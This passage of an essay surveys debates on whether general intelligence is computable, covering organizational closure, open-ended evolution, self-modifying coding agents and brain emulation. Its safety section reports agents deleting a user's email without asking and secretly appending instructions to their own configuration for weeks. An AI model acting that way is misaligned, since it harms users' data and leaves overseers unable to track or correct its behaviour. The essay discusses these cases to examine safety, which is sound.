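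3. Nobody can deduce one use from another. An engine block drives a car, but it can also serve as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight, a rack for wine bottles or a thing to crack coconuts on. Knowing that it is heavy enough to hold down paper tells you nothing about its corners.
4. A program works by deduction from a fixed stock of objects, properties and rules. It can combine these in a vast number of ways, but it cannot add a property that the stock doesn't already contain or imply.
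5. So a program cannot find a truly new use for anything, whereas crows, chimpanzees and, in a small way, even bacteria can.
6. Some behaviour of organisms is therefore uncomputable, and no program can have general intelligence, even in a robot's body.

A planning program could work out that an engine block opens coconuts if it already knew that the block has hard, sharp corners, that breakable things break when hit against such corners, and that coconuts are breakable. Roli and colleagues say that in that case the programmers have supplied the discovery.

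They also imagine a robot that has to open a coconut and has only an engine block, which it has been using as a paperweight. Throwing the coconut at a wall doesn't work. The robot moves about at random, bumps into the block and registers that it is hard and sharp. It might equally register that the block has shifted to the left, and it can't tell which of these facts will help. Opening the coconut may also take several steps that show no progress until the last one, so the robot can't tell whether it is getting closer. On this account it could succeed only by luck, and how long that would take is unknown.

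### Goals, bodies and what matters

Animals face the same vast number of irrelevant facts, yet they cope. The proposed explanation is that things matter to animals but not to programs. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, traces this to three differences between organisms and programs.

Organisms make and maintain themselves. A cell builds its own proteins, fats and DNA, maintains the internal chemistry these molecules need to fold and fit together, and controls what crosses its membrane. Each of these jobs depends on the others, an arrangement biologists call organizational closure. A cell that stops this work dies, so some things are good for it and others bad, and it has a goal that nobody gave it. A program's goal comes from people, even when it is as broad as continuing any piece of text.

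An organism's code and body are also inseparable. Engineers design computers so that the same software can run on different machines, whereas a cell's DNA is a physical part of the chemistry that reads and repairs it.

The third difference is that organisms live in what the statistician Leonard Savage called a large world. An animal in a forest gets scarce and ambiguous signals, and no rules specify which of them amount to a problem. Chess is a small world because its rules determine which moves are legal in any position, even though the number of possible games is enormous.

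Jaeger calls picking out what matters in a large world "relevance realization". *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) describes agency and cognition in its subtitle as "fundamentally not computational". A bacterium that swims towards sugar and away from a toxin is already realizing relevance in the most basic form. It has evolved to tell what helps it stay alive, without thinking about sugar.

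His view had not softened by July 2026, when he said in a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), that problem-solving starts only after someone has defined a problem, and that defining it cannot be a search through options because no options have been defined yet. AI researchers know a version of this as the frame problem, the difficulty of specifying what is relevant in a given situation. Jaeger says they have made no progress on it since the 1950s. He also says the limit follows logically from how algorithmic systems are designed, not from their test results.

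But he concedes that if intelligence just means solving problems, current AI shows plenty of it, which narrows the dispute a good deal. His definition of general intelligence includes setting one's own goals, while the one used here concerns only the range of tasks a system can learn and carry out. A program with no goals of its own could meet the second definition if it could pick out what mattered to a goal someone else had set.

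Jaeger applies the same reasoning to an old thought experiment in which surgeons replace a brain's neurons with artificial devices, one at a time, and the mind carries on. He discussed it in a February 2026 talk, *The Cyborg Myth*. He told Brain Inspired that what a neuron contributes depends on its history and surroundings, so nobody can list all its functions or be sure that a device performs them all. He is "pretty sure" such a brain would eventually fail, but accepts that this is an empirical question. His argument gives engineers a reason to keep testing each replacement, but it doesn't show that the replacements must fail.

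### Unlisted is not uncomputable

It seems true that nobody can list all the uses of a screwdriver, but a program can produce things that nobody has listed. For example, a very simple program could print every string of letters and spaces, shortest first. Even if its programmer never thought of using an engine block to open a coconut, it would eventually print "crack a coconut on a corner of the engine block", along with every other use that anyone could describe in English.

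That program would be useless in practice, because the phrase has 47 characters and nearly all of the about 2 × 10^67 strings of that length are gibberish. A useful program has to narrow the search to ideas worth trying and then test them. "Relevance realization" is a reasonable name for this serious problem, but the difficulty lies in speed and in learning what to look for, which doesn't by itself make anything uncomputable.

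To show that affordances are uncomputable in the strong sense, someone would have to state an exact question about them and prove that no program answers every case correctly. Roli and colleagues do not do this. One easy proof uses a box of electronic parts. The parts can be used to build a computer that runs a given program until it stops only if that program does stop, so judging every possible use correctly would require solving the halting problem. But as far as anyone knows, people can't solve it either, and they still improvise well. No finite record of human or animal behaviour can show that it is uncomputable, so observing crows wouldn't help.

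The claim that a program is limited to the categories its makers gave it fits a learning system much less well than it fits the planning program, which starts with entries such as "engine block" and "breakable". A neural network that receives camera images starts with the brightness of each pixel and has to build any notion of a sharp corner itself. Roli and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that the categories are still given "implicitly", through the learning algorithm and the training set-up, and that designers choose the measure of success.

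This answer would apply to animals too. A person's eyes have a fixed set of receptors supplied by evolution, and every visual discovery anyone has made started from their signals. If whatever a network can build from pixels was already implicit in the pixels, then the coconut trick was already implicit in the human retina. Counting learned categories as new in animals but old in machines assumes the very difference that needs to be proved.

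The same problem affects the robot. If it has broken eggs on table edges and learned that hard edges break shells, it could try the engine block without anyone having written a rule about corners. That would be an inference from experience, but crows and chimpanzees also draw on experience, and nobody disqualifies their solutions because of it.

Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit, which relied on stray electrical influences that nobody had described to the search, is a counterexample to the strongest version of the claim. It shows that a program connected to the physical world can exploit a property missing from its description of that world. But Thompson chose the goal and could score partial success, which the coconut robot supposedly cannot do, so the circuit doesn't show that a program can produce every improvisation.

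Roli and colleagues also say that a program's inputs entirely determine its outputs, so its own history contributes nothing. If "inputs" means what the program is receiving now, this isn't true of a trained network, because its response also depends on billions of stored numbers set by training, and often on a record of what it did earlier. The training came from outside the network, but an animal's genes and upbringing also come from outside the animal.

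### What current agents do with unfamiliar tools

AI agents are now much less like the planning program of 2022. Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026), in *Genealogies of organizational closure*, describe language models that adapt within a conversation without changes to their parameters, use tools and respond to the results, and carry memories into later sessions. Such an agent can read the instructions for a tool that didn't exist when it was trained, try the tool, and change its approach when something goes wrong, which is much of what the coconut robot was supposed to be unable to do.

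The engine block is no longer a fair test. If someone asks a current model how to open a coconut with only an engine block, it will suggest using a corner, but it may have learned this from the 2022 paper. A better test would use a new object with a useful property that nobody has described, and would compare the agent's success with that of random attempts.

Rubin and colleagues do not think tools and memory close the gap between an AI agent and a living thing. People still supply the agent's objectives, training, hardware and power. The agent's feedback loops pass information but do not rebuild the machinery that makes them possible. The researchers therefore call these features "engineered approximations of closure".

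As a description of today's agents, this is accurate. None of them manufactures its own chips. But the objection has moved from what a program can do to what it is, and it doesn't name a task that a system without closure must fail. Rubin and colleagues separate three claims that people make with the word "non-computable":

- No algorithm can generate the system's behaviour.
- No finite formal system can describe it completely.
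- Computational explanations leave out something important, such as meaning, even when their predictions are right.

Only the first of these would rule out a program that behaves like an organism. When they themselves call closure "non-computable", they say they mean that an algorithmic description cannot fully capture how a living thing produces the conditions of its own existence, not that nobody can simulate it. One could accept this and still expect a program to do any mental task a person can.

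Rubin and colleagues come closer to the first claim when they defend Robert Rosen, a theoretical biologist who argued from the 1950s that living organization has no complete computational model. Other researchers had written a program that reproduces Rosen's scheme. They object that this program may never finish, and say that if every computation has to end, Rosen was right. They call these conclusions provisional. But a Turing machine is allowed to run forever. A program that prints the digits of pi never finishes, yet each digit appears after finitely many steps. Rubin and colleagues add that no algorithm can tell, for every possible network of reactions, whether it will close on itself. That may be so, but a cell can live and a simulation can run without such an algorithm.

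Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, cites two recent findings that are less favorable to AI. In 2025 Mancoridis and colleagues reported that some models pass tests on a concept's definition even though their representations of the concept are incoherent. In 2026 Hu and colleagues found that further training by trial and reward brought large gains on the kinds of task it covered, but that the gains carried over unevenly to other kinds, and often not at all. These findings are good reasons not to assume that an agent with high scores will cope with anything unfamiliar. But they are weak evidence that AI cannot have general intelligence, because a learner with gaps in its experience would also be expected to show uneven transfer.

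Bakshi's own thesis is broader than Jaeger's and doesn't require life. He proposes 23 constraints on general intelligence, including having a body, causal reasoning, its own goals, and the ability to take part in institutions. He argues that none reduces to another, so progress on one doesn't automatically bring progress on the others, and scaling up current models won't be enough by itself. He borrows this idea of irreducibility from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that psychology and economics have laws that nobody can translate into physics, even though everything they study is physical.

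The conclusion about scaling doesn't follow from this. Two properties can belong to different sciences and still have a common cause. Human evolution produced bodies, causal reasoning and institutions without anyone solving them one at a time, and broad training might also improve several abilities together. Experiments can test this. Bakshi predicts that, within one generation of models, no single advance will bring proportional gains on both tasks that need a body and tasks that don't. He says the prediction would be refuted by one model that made such gains with the same parameters and no special tuning for either kind of task.

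Jaeger and his co-authors could dismiss any success by an AI agent as mimicry, a reshuffling of discoveries that people made first. Roli and colleagues admit that if nobody can tell a sophisticated imitation from real agency by observation, their argument "may be of no practical importance". They reply that their account of agency explains more, including how organisms repair themselves. That might be a good reason for a biologist to adopt the account, but it doesn't help anyone predict what a program will be unable to do.

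### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

The entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith reach a similar conclusion from mathematics. Their book first appeared in 2022, and the revised and expanded edition, Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, keeps the core argument. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system.
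2. To do that, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts how this system behaves.
3. The brain is a complex system. Averaging its behaviour over time loses information, and what it does next depends on much more than its last step or two.
4. No mathematics can model such a system well enough.
5. So a machine with human-level intelligence is impossible.

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that the fourth step confuses two meanings of "cannot". He is willing to grant that nobody at present knows how to model the brain fully, but this does not mean that nobody ever could. The halting problem is impossible to solve in this second sense because there is a proof, and Landgrebe and Smith offer no such proof about modelling the brain. They say a solution would take a greater advance than the invention of calculus, and they cite physicists such as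 Heisenberg and Feynman who thought it would never come. Rapaport thinks this shows only that the problem is difficult in practice, and he compares the argument to saying that nobody can reach the Moon because no ladder is long enough.

He also doubts that engineers need the model. In his usage, an emulation copies the steps by which a brain gets its results, while a simulation only has to get the same results. Human intelligence varies, and a machine would only have to fall somewhere within the human range. People get by with partial and often mistaken models of a complicated world, so it seems unfair to demand better of a machine.

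Landgrebe and Smith deny that they ask for perfection. They say nobody has even a rough model of how a foraging parrot solves a problem it has never met, so there is nothing to approximate. This is a better argument than the one Rapaport attacks, but it still assumes that engineers must understand an ability before they can build it. Developers of a language model choose a network, a body of text and a training goal without starting from a theory of conversation, and find out afterwards what the system can do.

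One of their more specific claims already looks doubtful. In the first edition, published a few months before ChatGPT, they wrote that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately in any given conversation. By 2023, Rapaport thought that ChatGPT arguably did respond appropriately, though he agreed with them that it understood nothing.

Their argument is mostly about prediction, so the reply to the argument from chaos also applies here. Engineers don't have to predict a particular person's behavior to build something that behaves as a possible person might.

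### An artificial organism

Jaeger and his co-authors allow that people could make a general intelligence. Jaeger predicts that if one ever appears, it will come from a biological laboratory. Roli and colleagues suggest robots or computing devices built from living cells, a route that would include the neuron cultures and brain organoids discussed later. Jaeger told Brain Inspired that a device with real judgment could exist, but that it would need hardware that maintains, rearranges and manufactures itself. He considers brain-inspired chips only a timid first step, doesn't expect anything like the full device soon, and says nobody is working on one.

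Chemists are at least working on simpler systems, such as artificial cells and networks of reactions, which Rubin and colleagues suggest might sustain primitive forms of closure. They also note that designers inevitably build their own choices into such a system, so it can be hard to tell whether it maintains itself or merely carries out the designers' plan. Researchers would need a reliable way to detect closure before they could claim to have created it.

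Landgrebe and Smith reject this route as well, because engineers would have to model every working part of an organism, and each part is itself a complex system. Rapaport answers that people have often built things they could not fully analyse, such as steam engines. People who grow cells can also let the cells do much of the building.

Closure may be necessary for general intelligence, but it is far from sufficient, since every bacterium maintains itself without being generally intelligent. Even if researchers built a system with full closure, most of the work would remain. In nature, the rest took billions of years of evolution, and Roli and colleagues also attribute evolution's open-endedness to the agency of organisms.

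They are somewhat apprehensive about the prospect. They say an intelligence that chose its own goals would "by definition" not share human interests, and that people might not be able to control it. The first claim doesn't follow, since a creature that chooses its goals can choose to care about others, as people often do. The worry about control is more serious, because a machine that repaired and rebuilt itself would depend much less on the people who made it.

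## The view that intelligence comes from undirected search, not design

Human intelligence evolved without a designer or a plan. Some people conclude that general intelligence can only arise from an undirected process like this. In this debate, "non-algorithmic" usually means not written by anyone, or impossible to predict. In one argument, the word has a stronger sense, and the conclusion is that algorithms alone can never keep increasing general intelligence.

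### The regress argument

*AI is not enough*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues roughly as follows:

1. Suppose a problem has an algorithmic solution. Something has to find the algorithm.
2. Either another algorithm finds it, or something non-algorithmic does.
3. An AI has only algorithms, so a second algorithm must find the first, a third must find the second, and so on.
4. The chain cannot go on for ever, so something non-algorithmic must start it.
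5. However good an AI is, some better starting program exists that no known algorithm can find. Further rises in general intelligence therefore always need a non-algorithmic source.

The post's author still expected intelligence to keep growing in an "emergent" way, from a mix of human and animal intuition, machine precision and the order in non-living nature.

The replies under the post are better than the argument. Steps 1 to 4 show at most that the chain needs one non-algorithmic beginning. A commenter imagined the finger of God putting intelligence into a machine, which then designs a better machine, and so on. The regress ends with the first machine, and everything afterwards can be algorithmic. Step 5 requires new non-algorithmic help every time, which the earlier steps don't support.

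The starting point needn't be intelligent either. A programmer's brain produces an AI's first program, evolution produced the brain, and evolution runs on chemistry and physics. The same commenter wrote that, as far as anyone knows, all of these are algorithmic. Perhaps the laws of physics didn't come from an algorithm, but a computer can run a program wherever the program came from.

The author partly conceded this, accepting that if the universe already runs on an algorithm, everything else could follow from it. But the author argued that the universe's laws would then be arbitrary, found that plainly false, and preferred to believe in a deeper order that is still at work. This belief concerns why nature has its laws, and the regress is not evidence for it.

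Finding an algorithm is also less mysterious than step 3 suggests, because generating and testing candidates is itself an algorithm. Another commenter applied this to puzzles whose answers are easy to check. A program can run all possible programs in rotation, giving each program of L bits about 2^-L of its time, and check whatever they print. If some L-bit program solves the puzzles quickly, the search solves them too, about 2^L times more slowly. That factor doesn't grow with the size of the puzzles, but for a 1,000-bit program it is about 10^301, so a practical search needs a more efficient method, such as building new programs from pieces of old ones.

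A further reply applied the same argument to non-algorithmic methods, which must also come from somewhere. If only another non-algorithmic method could supply one, there is a second regress, and by the same reasoning an algorithm must end it. The author answered that a "fundamentally indeterminate" event could end the regress, as quantum mechanics suggests. But a computer can also use random events, and by the 1956 theorem on coin flips, they do not expand what it can compute.

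Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, give a mathematical relative of the regress. They argue that a system with fixed rules and a fixed starting state can never generate irreducible new information. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x. One can print the system's state after t steps from its rules, its starting state and the number t, so

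K(state at t) ≤ K(rules) + K(start) + K(t) + a constant.

Even if t is 10^100, writing it down takes only a few hundred bits.

The bound is correct, but it applies to every deterministic computable system, so it can't separate machines from people unless people aren't such systems. Hegelich and colleagues accept that physical systems are fixed in this sense and that joining finitely many agents together doesn't help. They propose lasting external memory as a way around the limit, but a memory is also a physical system. The bound also doesn't account for the work of computing. A program can start with little more than the rules of Go, play against itself, and find moves that no expert foresaw, even though those moves contain almost no new information as measured by K.

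### Why a fixed goal might get in the way

A better argument for undirected search starts from how evolution works. In artificial evolution, a program keeps a population of candidates, makes altered copies, scores them, lets the better ones leave more copies, and repeats the process. Usually the programmer fixes the scoring rule in advance. Researchers on open-endedness think this is a mistake when the goal is far away, because the steps that lead to it may not look like progress. In a maze, for example, rewarding closeness to the exit can draw the search into a dead end beside it when the correct route starts by leading away. Nobody knows what the early steps towards general intelligence look like, so any rule for scoring them is likely to mislead the search.

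Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman call the useful intermediate results stepping stones. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a program called POET. The program trains simulated agents, each on its own terrain, while making new terrains through small random changes. It occasionally moves an agent to a different terrain. Agents trained this way eventually crossed terrains that agents trained directly on those terrains could not.

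This is good evidence that aiming straight at a hard goal can fail, but it doesn't show that search works best without goals. POET and natural selection both have local goals, even though they have no final one. *TerraLingua* (2026), which describes a simulated society of AI agents, points out that POET still optimises success at a task, and natural selection favours reproduction at every step.

Language models fit the view that intelligence doesn't have to be designed, since nobody designs their abilities. But they are a problem for the stronger claim that the search must be undirected. Their developers begin by training them on one fixed goal, predicting the next piece of text, and this produces a good deal of intelligence even though the goal doesn't describe it.

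### Novelty and learnability

"Keeps producing interesting things" is too vague to test, so Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness by what an observer can predict. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting product number T after seeing the first t products, and let E stand for the average over chance. A system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

- **Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. If the observer stops learning at t, some later product is always harder to predict.
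- **Learnability:** whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the history makes any given future product easier to predict.

Both conditions hold if an observer who has seen t products predicts product T with an error of T − t. After 10 products, the error is 5 for product 15 and 90 for product 100. After 90 products, the error for product 100 falls to 10.

Randomness alone fails the test. An observer of television static soon learns its statistics, and after that the static gets no harder to predict. If someone keeps switching the set to unrelated random channels, each new channel may surprise the observer, but the earlier ones don't help predict it.

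Whether a process is open-ended depends on the observer. A program that keeps producing new aircraft designs might be open-ended to an engineer, but a mouse could learn nothing from the designs and a sufficiently advanced alien would find nothing new in them. Someone with a copy of the program, its random numbers and a much faster computer could predict every design by running the program first. A process can therefore be open-ended in this sense and still be completely computable.

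Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. They study an agent that repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward. For each level of average reward ρ, they define

B(ρ) = the smallest I(θ; A) among choices A whose average reward is at least ρ,

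where θ is the unknown truth about the environment and I(θ; A) is the information about θ that the choice reflects. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep raising its reward so that the information needed grows in proportion to time.

With n possible actions this can't happen, because identifying the best one never takes more than log n of information. Their open-ended example amounts to an endless row of switches with hidden values that average −1. The agent may turn on any finite number of them and receives the total, plus noise. Only about 16% of the switches have positive values, but there are always more of these to find. This definition captures improvement much better, though it brings back a fixed measure of success, which Stanley and Lehman wanted to do without.

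### What open-ended and self-modifying systems have achieved

Most open-ended programs eventually stop producing anything new. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AdA, an agent that learned in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks. It began to gain new abilities more slowly after about a month of training, because the tasks were not rich enough and its network was too small. POET would also stall once its agents could cross every terrain its encoding allows.

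Self-modifying systems try to get round such limits by changing the learner. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites any part of its own code once it has proved that the change is useful. In practice such proofs are almost never available. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with testing:

1. Start an archive with one coding agent, made of a language model and simple tools for running commands and editing files.
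2. Pick a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring but giving every agent some chance.
3. Have the parent study records of its own test runs, propose an improvement and edit its own code.
4. Test the new agent on programming tasks. Keep it if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

They ran 80 rounds on each of two sets of programming tasks, SWE-bench and Polyglot. They then tested the agent that did best on SWE-bench, both with other language models and on Polyglot.

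| Test | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini instead | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, using the agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |

The last three rows suggest that the changes were useful beyond a single model or test. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, as the stepping-stone idea predicts. Progress was slower when Zhang and colleagues removed the archive. But that version always built on the latest working agent, even after a bad change, so the comparison is better evidence for keeping old versions than for giving up goals.

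The code around the language model improved, giving the agents finer editing tools and a way to make several attempts and choose the best. The model, which a company had already trained, never changed and supplied most of the general ability. The agents could not alter the procedure that picked parent agents. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

Others have since extended the method. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive whole family lines of agents are, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while it works. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) presents another evolutionary coding agent.

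The society in *TerraLingua* comes closer to having no goal. Its agents, which run on language models, gather energy, reproduce, die and leave texts that later agents can read and build on. They developed cooperative norms, division of labour, attempts at government and branching families of texts. It is hard to tell how much of this they invented, because the models were trained on human writing, which includes descriptions of constitutions and other institutions.

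All of these systems run on ordinary computers. The Darwin Gödel Machine writes Python, so it does nothing uncomputable, even though its makers couldn't foresee which agents it would produce.

### Links to undecidability

Logicians call an uncomputable yes-or-no question, such as the halting problem, undecidable. Several researchers have connected undecidability with open-ended evolution, but their results do not show that evolution itself is uncomputable.

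Day (2011), in *Computability, Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and an inherent limit*, asks whether a theory could say which genetic states evolution will ever reach, such as another pandemic of the 1918 influenza strain. If there are few possible states, one can run a model until it repeats itself and check which states it reached. But even the smallest of influenza's eight genome segments has about 4^800 possible sequences, so Day treats the possibilities as infinite. Each state of the population is represented by a whole number, and a computable rule G produces the next state from the present one: E(n + 1) = G(E(n)). Evolution is open-ended if it never returns to an earlier state.

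The theorem is that a theory can answer every question of the form "will evolution ever reach state x?" if and only if evolution is progressive. Roughly, this means that a computable method can renumber the states so that evolution always moves to a higher number. One can then run the model until it passes the number of x. If x hasn't appeared by then, it never will. Without such a numbering, no method can answer all these questions, even though each generation is computable.

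Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, go further and claim that a strong form of open-endedness requires undecidability. By some measures, a program that counts upwards produces ever more complex numbers. They therefore use measures that rate random strings as simple, and require that complexity never falls back far. They call a state adapted if a program of at most ε bits can reproduce the environment from it. They prove that if a computable system keeps reaching adapted states whose complexity grows in this way, no program can list the times at which it reaches them. Otherwise, the listing program and a position in the list would be a simple description of each state, and the complexity would keep dropping back.

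Anyone could still run such a system and get every state in turn. Only the times when it adapts would be uncomputable. The proof also assumes infinitely many states, and the one worked example, based on a model by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, cannot run without a solution to the halting problem.

It is doubtful that any ordinary program could meet the definition. If the system and its environment are both computable, a second program can run every program of up to ε bits on every state, in rotation, and record each success. It would then list infinitely many adapted times, which the theorem forbids. The definition therefore seems too strict for computers, and the result gives no evidence that life meets it.

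In *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025) tested what they call "undecidability-adjacent" mechanisms in simulations. They ran 1,000 networks of 100 on-off switches at each level of connection, each for a million steps. A network scored higher if it settled into one long-lasting cycle after another. Ordinary networks scored close to zero. In evenly built networks, occasional jumps between sets of rules worked best when connections were sparse, and rules based on "possibly" and "necessarily" worked best when they were dense. Constant random mutation of the rules did badly.

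This is useful evidence about what sustains variety, and López-Díaz and colleagues are careful to call their score a finite-time proxy. But a network of 100 switches has 2^100 states, a finite number, so a program could in principle determine which of them the network can reach.

### The safety argument

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, argue that the unpredictability of open-ended AI is a danger in itself:

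1. By the novelty condition, whatever an observer has seen by time t, there will be later products that are harder to predict.
2. Some of them may be harmful. A system that makes scientific discoveries might eventually discover how to make a dangerous biological agent.
3. With an ordinary learning system, people can at least expect behaviour that earns a high reward. An open-ended system has no fixed goal to reason from.
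4. A product that looks safe at time t is therefore no guide to later ones, and nobody can certify the system once and for all.

Under the definition, each new product can be harder to predict than the last, easier, or equally hard. The novelty condition is about an observer who stops learning at time t, whereas the learnability condition requires that more observation improve prediction. If the error in predicting the product at time T is T − t, an observer who keeps up always has an error of 1 for the next product, however long the system runs. If it is √T − √t, both conditions still hold and the next product gets easier to predict over time. If it is T² − t², the next product gets harder to predict. One has to measure a real system to find out which of these it resembles.

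The best reply builds on Hughes and colleagues' point that once people can't follow a system's products, it is no longer learnable for them and so no longer open-ended. Designers who want open-endedness for human observers therefore have to build systems that people can keep understanding. This requirement doesn't guarantee that a system will stay understandable, since it can keep working after it stops counting as open-ended. But developers could test whether people are getting worse at predicting the next product and, if they are, treat that as a warning sign and slow the system down.

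People can also limit what a system does without foreseeing what it will produce. Nobody can predict a Go program's next move, but the program can only place a stone on the board. Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits, recorded every change, and found no harmful behaviour. But they warn that repeated selection for test scores could amplify faults the tests don't measure. Isolation is also much harder once an agent has to act in the outside world.

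Sheth and colleagues give two examples from OpenClaw, a software agent that people run on their own accounts. One agent began deleting its user's email after its memory system dropped an instruction to ask first. An agent with a fixed goal could fail in the same way, so this failure is weak evidence of novelty. Another agent set up a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks.

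The second case supports the most solid part of their argument. A safety check applies only to the version checked, so a system that rewrites itself needs new checks as it changes. Waiting for each check slows those changes, which is a clear example of the trade-off Sheth and colleagues describe between speed, novelty and safety.

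## The view that ordinary computation is enough

The self-rewriting agents of the last section all run on ordinary computers. Many people expect that general intelligence will too, whether engineers design it, train it or let it evolve. "Computation" here means anything a Turing machine can do, with a supply of random numbers if it needs one. The case for this view rests partly on an argument from physics about what a computer could do in principle, and partly on what trained programs already do.

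### The argument from a simulated brain

The argument from physics runs like this:

1. Given enough time and memory, a computer can simulate anything that obeys the known laws of physics, as accurately as anyone needs.
2. Brains obey those laws. A neuron fires because charged atoms flow through its membrane, which is ordinary chemistry and electricity.
3. A brain doesn't have to be exact to work. Its molecules jostle, some of its cells die, and its owner carries on thinking. A simulation with errors smaller than these disturbances would behave as that brain might have behaved.
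4. So a computer running such a simulation, with a real or simulated body attached, could do whatever the person could do, including learning unfamiliar tasks.

The first premise is the bold physical Church–Turing thesis, limited to laws that physicists already know. Where those laws give only probabilities, the program can draw random numbers with the same probabilities. The argument is attractive because it requires no theory of intelligence. Nobody has to know what understanding is or how people improvise, because simulating a brain's physics should also reproduce whatever gives rise to these abilities.

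"Enough time and memory" may be more than any computer could have, though. The obvious way to simulate a group of two-state quantum particles exactly needs memory that doubles with each added particle. Three hundred particles would take about 10^90 numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A practical simulation would have to work at a coarser level, such as whole neurons and their connections, and the argument doesn't establish which level is detailed enough.

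Opponents object to different parts of the argument. Penrose denies that the known laws of physics cover everything a brain does. Lucas never says which premise is false, but he thinks one must be because Gödel's theorem refutes the conclusion. However, Koellner explained that an idealised mind could be a Turing machine without knowing which one, and a simulated mathematician who had never seen its own code could be in that position.

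Roli, Jaeger and their colleagues accept ordinary physics but deny that any fixed stock of properties and rules can capture an organism, so they would expect a simulation to fail once the organism found a new use for something. That is plausible for a planning program but much less so for a simulation of matter, which doesn't list uses such as "paperweight" or "coconut opener". It represents a hard corner and a brittle shell, and if a simulated hand brings them together fast enough, the shell cracks. Jaeger raises a better objection, that artificial neurons might lack functions nobody had thought to list, but this only counts against simulating too coarsely.

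Landgrebe and Smith reject the first premise for complex systems such as brains. As Rapaport pointed out, they have shown only that nobody can write a model of such a system now. People who think intelligence has to evolve can accept all the premises, since a simulated brain would copy what evolution has already found.

The philosopher John Searle raised a different objection in 1980, arguing that we have no more reason to expect a simulated brain to understand anything than to expect a simulated rainstorm to make us wet. This may be a serious problem for claims about understanding or consciousness. It matters less when general intelligence means the ability to do a range of tasks, because a simulated accountant would still produce usable accounts.

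### How far brain emulation has got

In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish emulation from simulation much as Rapaport does. An emulation reproduces a brain's internal causes at some chosen level of detail, while a simulation reproduces only its outputs. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. An emulation would find the memory or report that there wasn't one. The argument from physics requires an emulation in this sense.

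To make one, researchers record neurons in a living animal, then preserve and slice its brain and trace the wiring, known as the connectome. Finally they fit a computer model to both sets of data. Recording has improved a good deal since the philosophers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for the field in 2008:

| Method | Neurons recorded at once, about 2008 | By 2025 |
|---|---|---|
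| Electrodes | A few hundred | Several thousand |
| Calcium imaging (cells glow when active, but slowly) | A few thousand | Nearly all of a larval zebrafish's brain, or about a million in a mouse's cortex |
| Voltage imaging (fast enough to show single spikes) | Hundreds | Tens of thousands |

Zanichelli and colleagues put the overall gain at about a hundredfold, counting both the number of neurons recorded and the sampling rate. Still, no method has captured single spikes from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once.

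Wiring diagrams have come further. Researchers have complete ones for the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, and for several adult fruit flies. They have also imaged the whole brains of some larval zebrafish and are proofreading the results. The cost per neuron fell from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm to about $100 for the zebrafish. At that rate, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost about $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace.

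Models of the worm in simulated bodies now reproduce particular behaviours, and whole-brain models of the fly reproduce the known activity of some circuits. Large computer clusters have run networks approaching the size of a human brain, but these used greatly simplified neurons and wiring that was not copied from any person's brain, so they tested the hardware more than any theory of the brain.

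Scientists have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986 but still have no emulation that does everything a worm does. The models lack data they would be expected to need, so this failure is not a sign that neurons do something uncomputable. A wiring diagram shows which cells connect but usually contains little information about the molecules that determine how strongly one cell affects another. Many different settings of a model often fit passive recordings equally well. Most models also leave out neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. Data on wiring and activity from the same animal are, in the report's words, "exceptionally rare".

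A fair test would start with data on the wiring, molecules and activity of a single worm, including its responses when experimenters switched particular neurons on and off. If the best models then stopped improving while their errors were still much larger than the worm's own variability, people who think neurons are computable would need to explain why. They would first suspect, reasonably, that the models were missing some detail. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend collecting roughly this kind of data from worms, fish larvae and flies before attempting mammals. They estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation.

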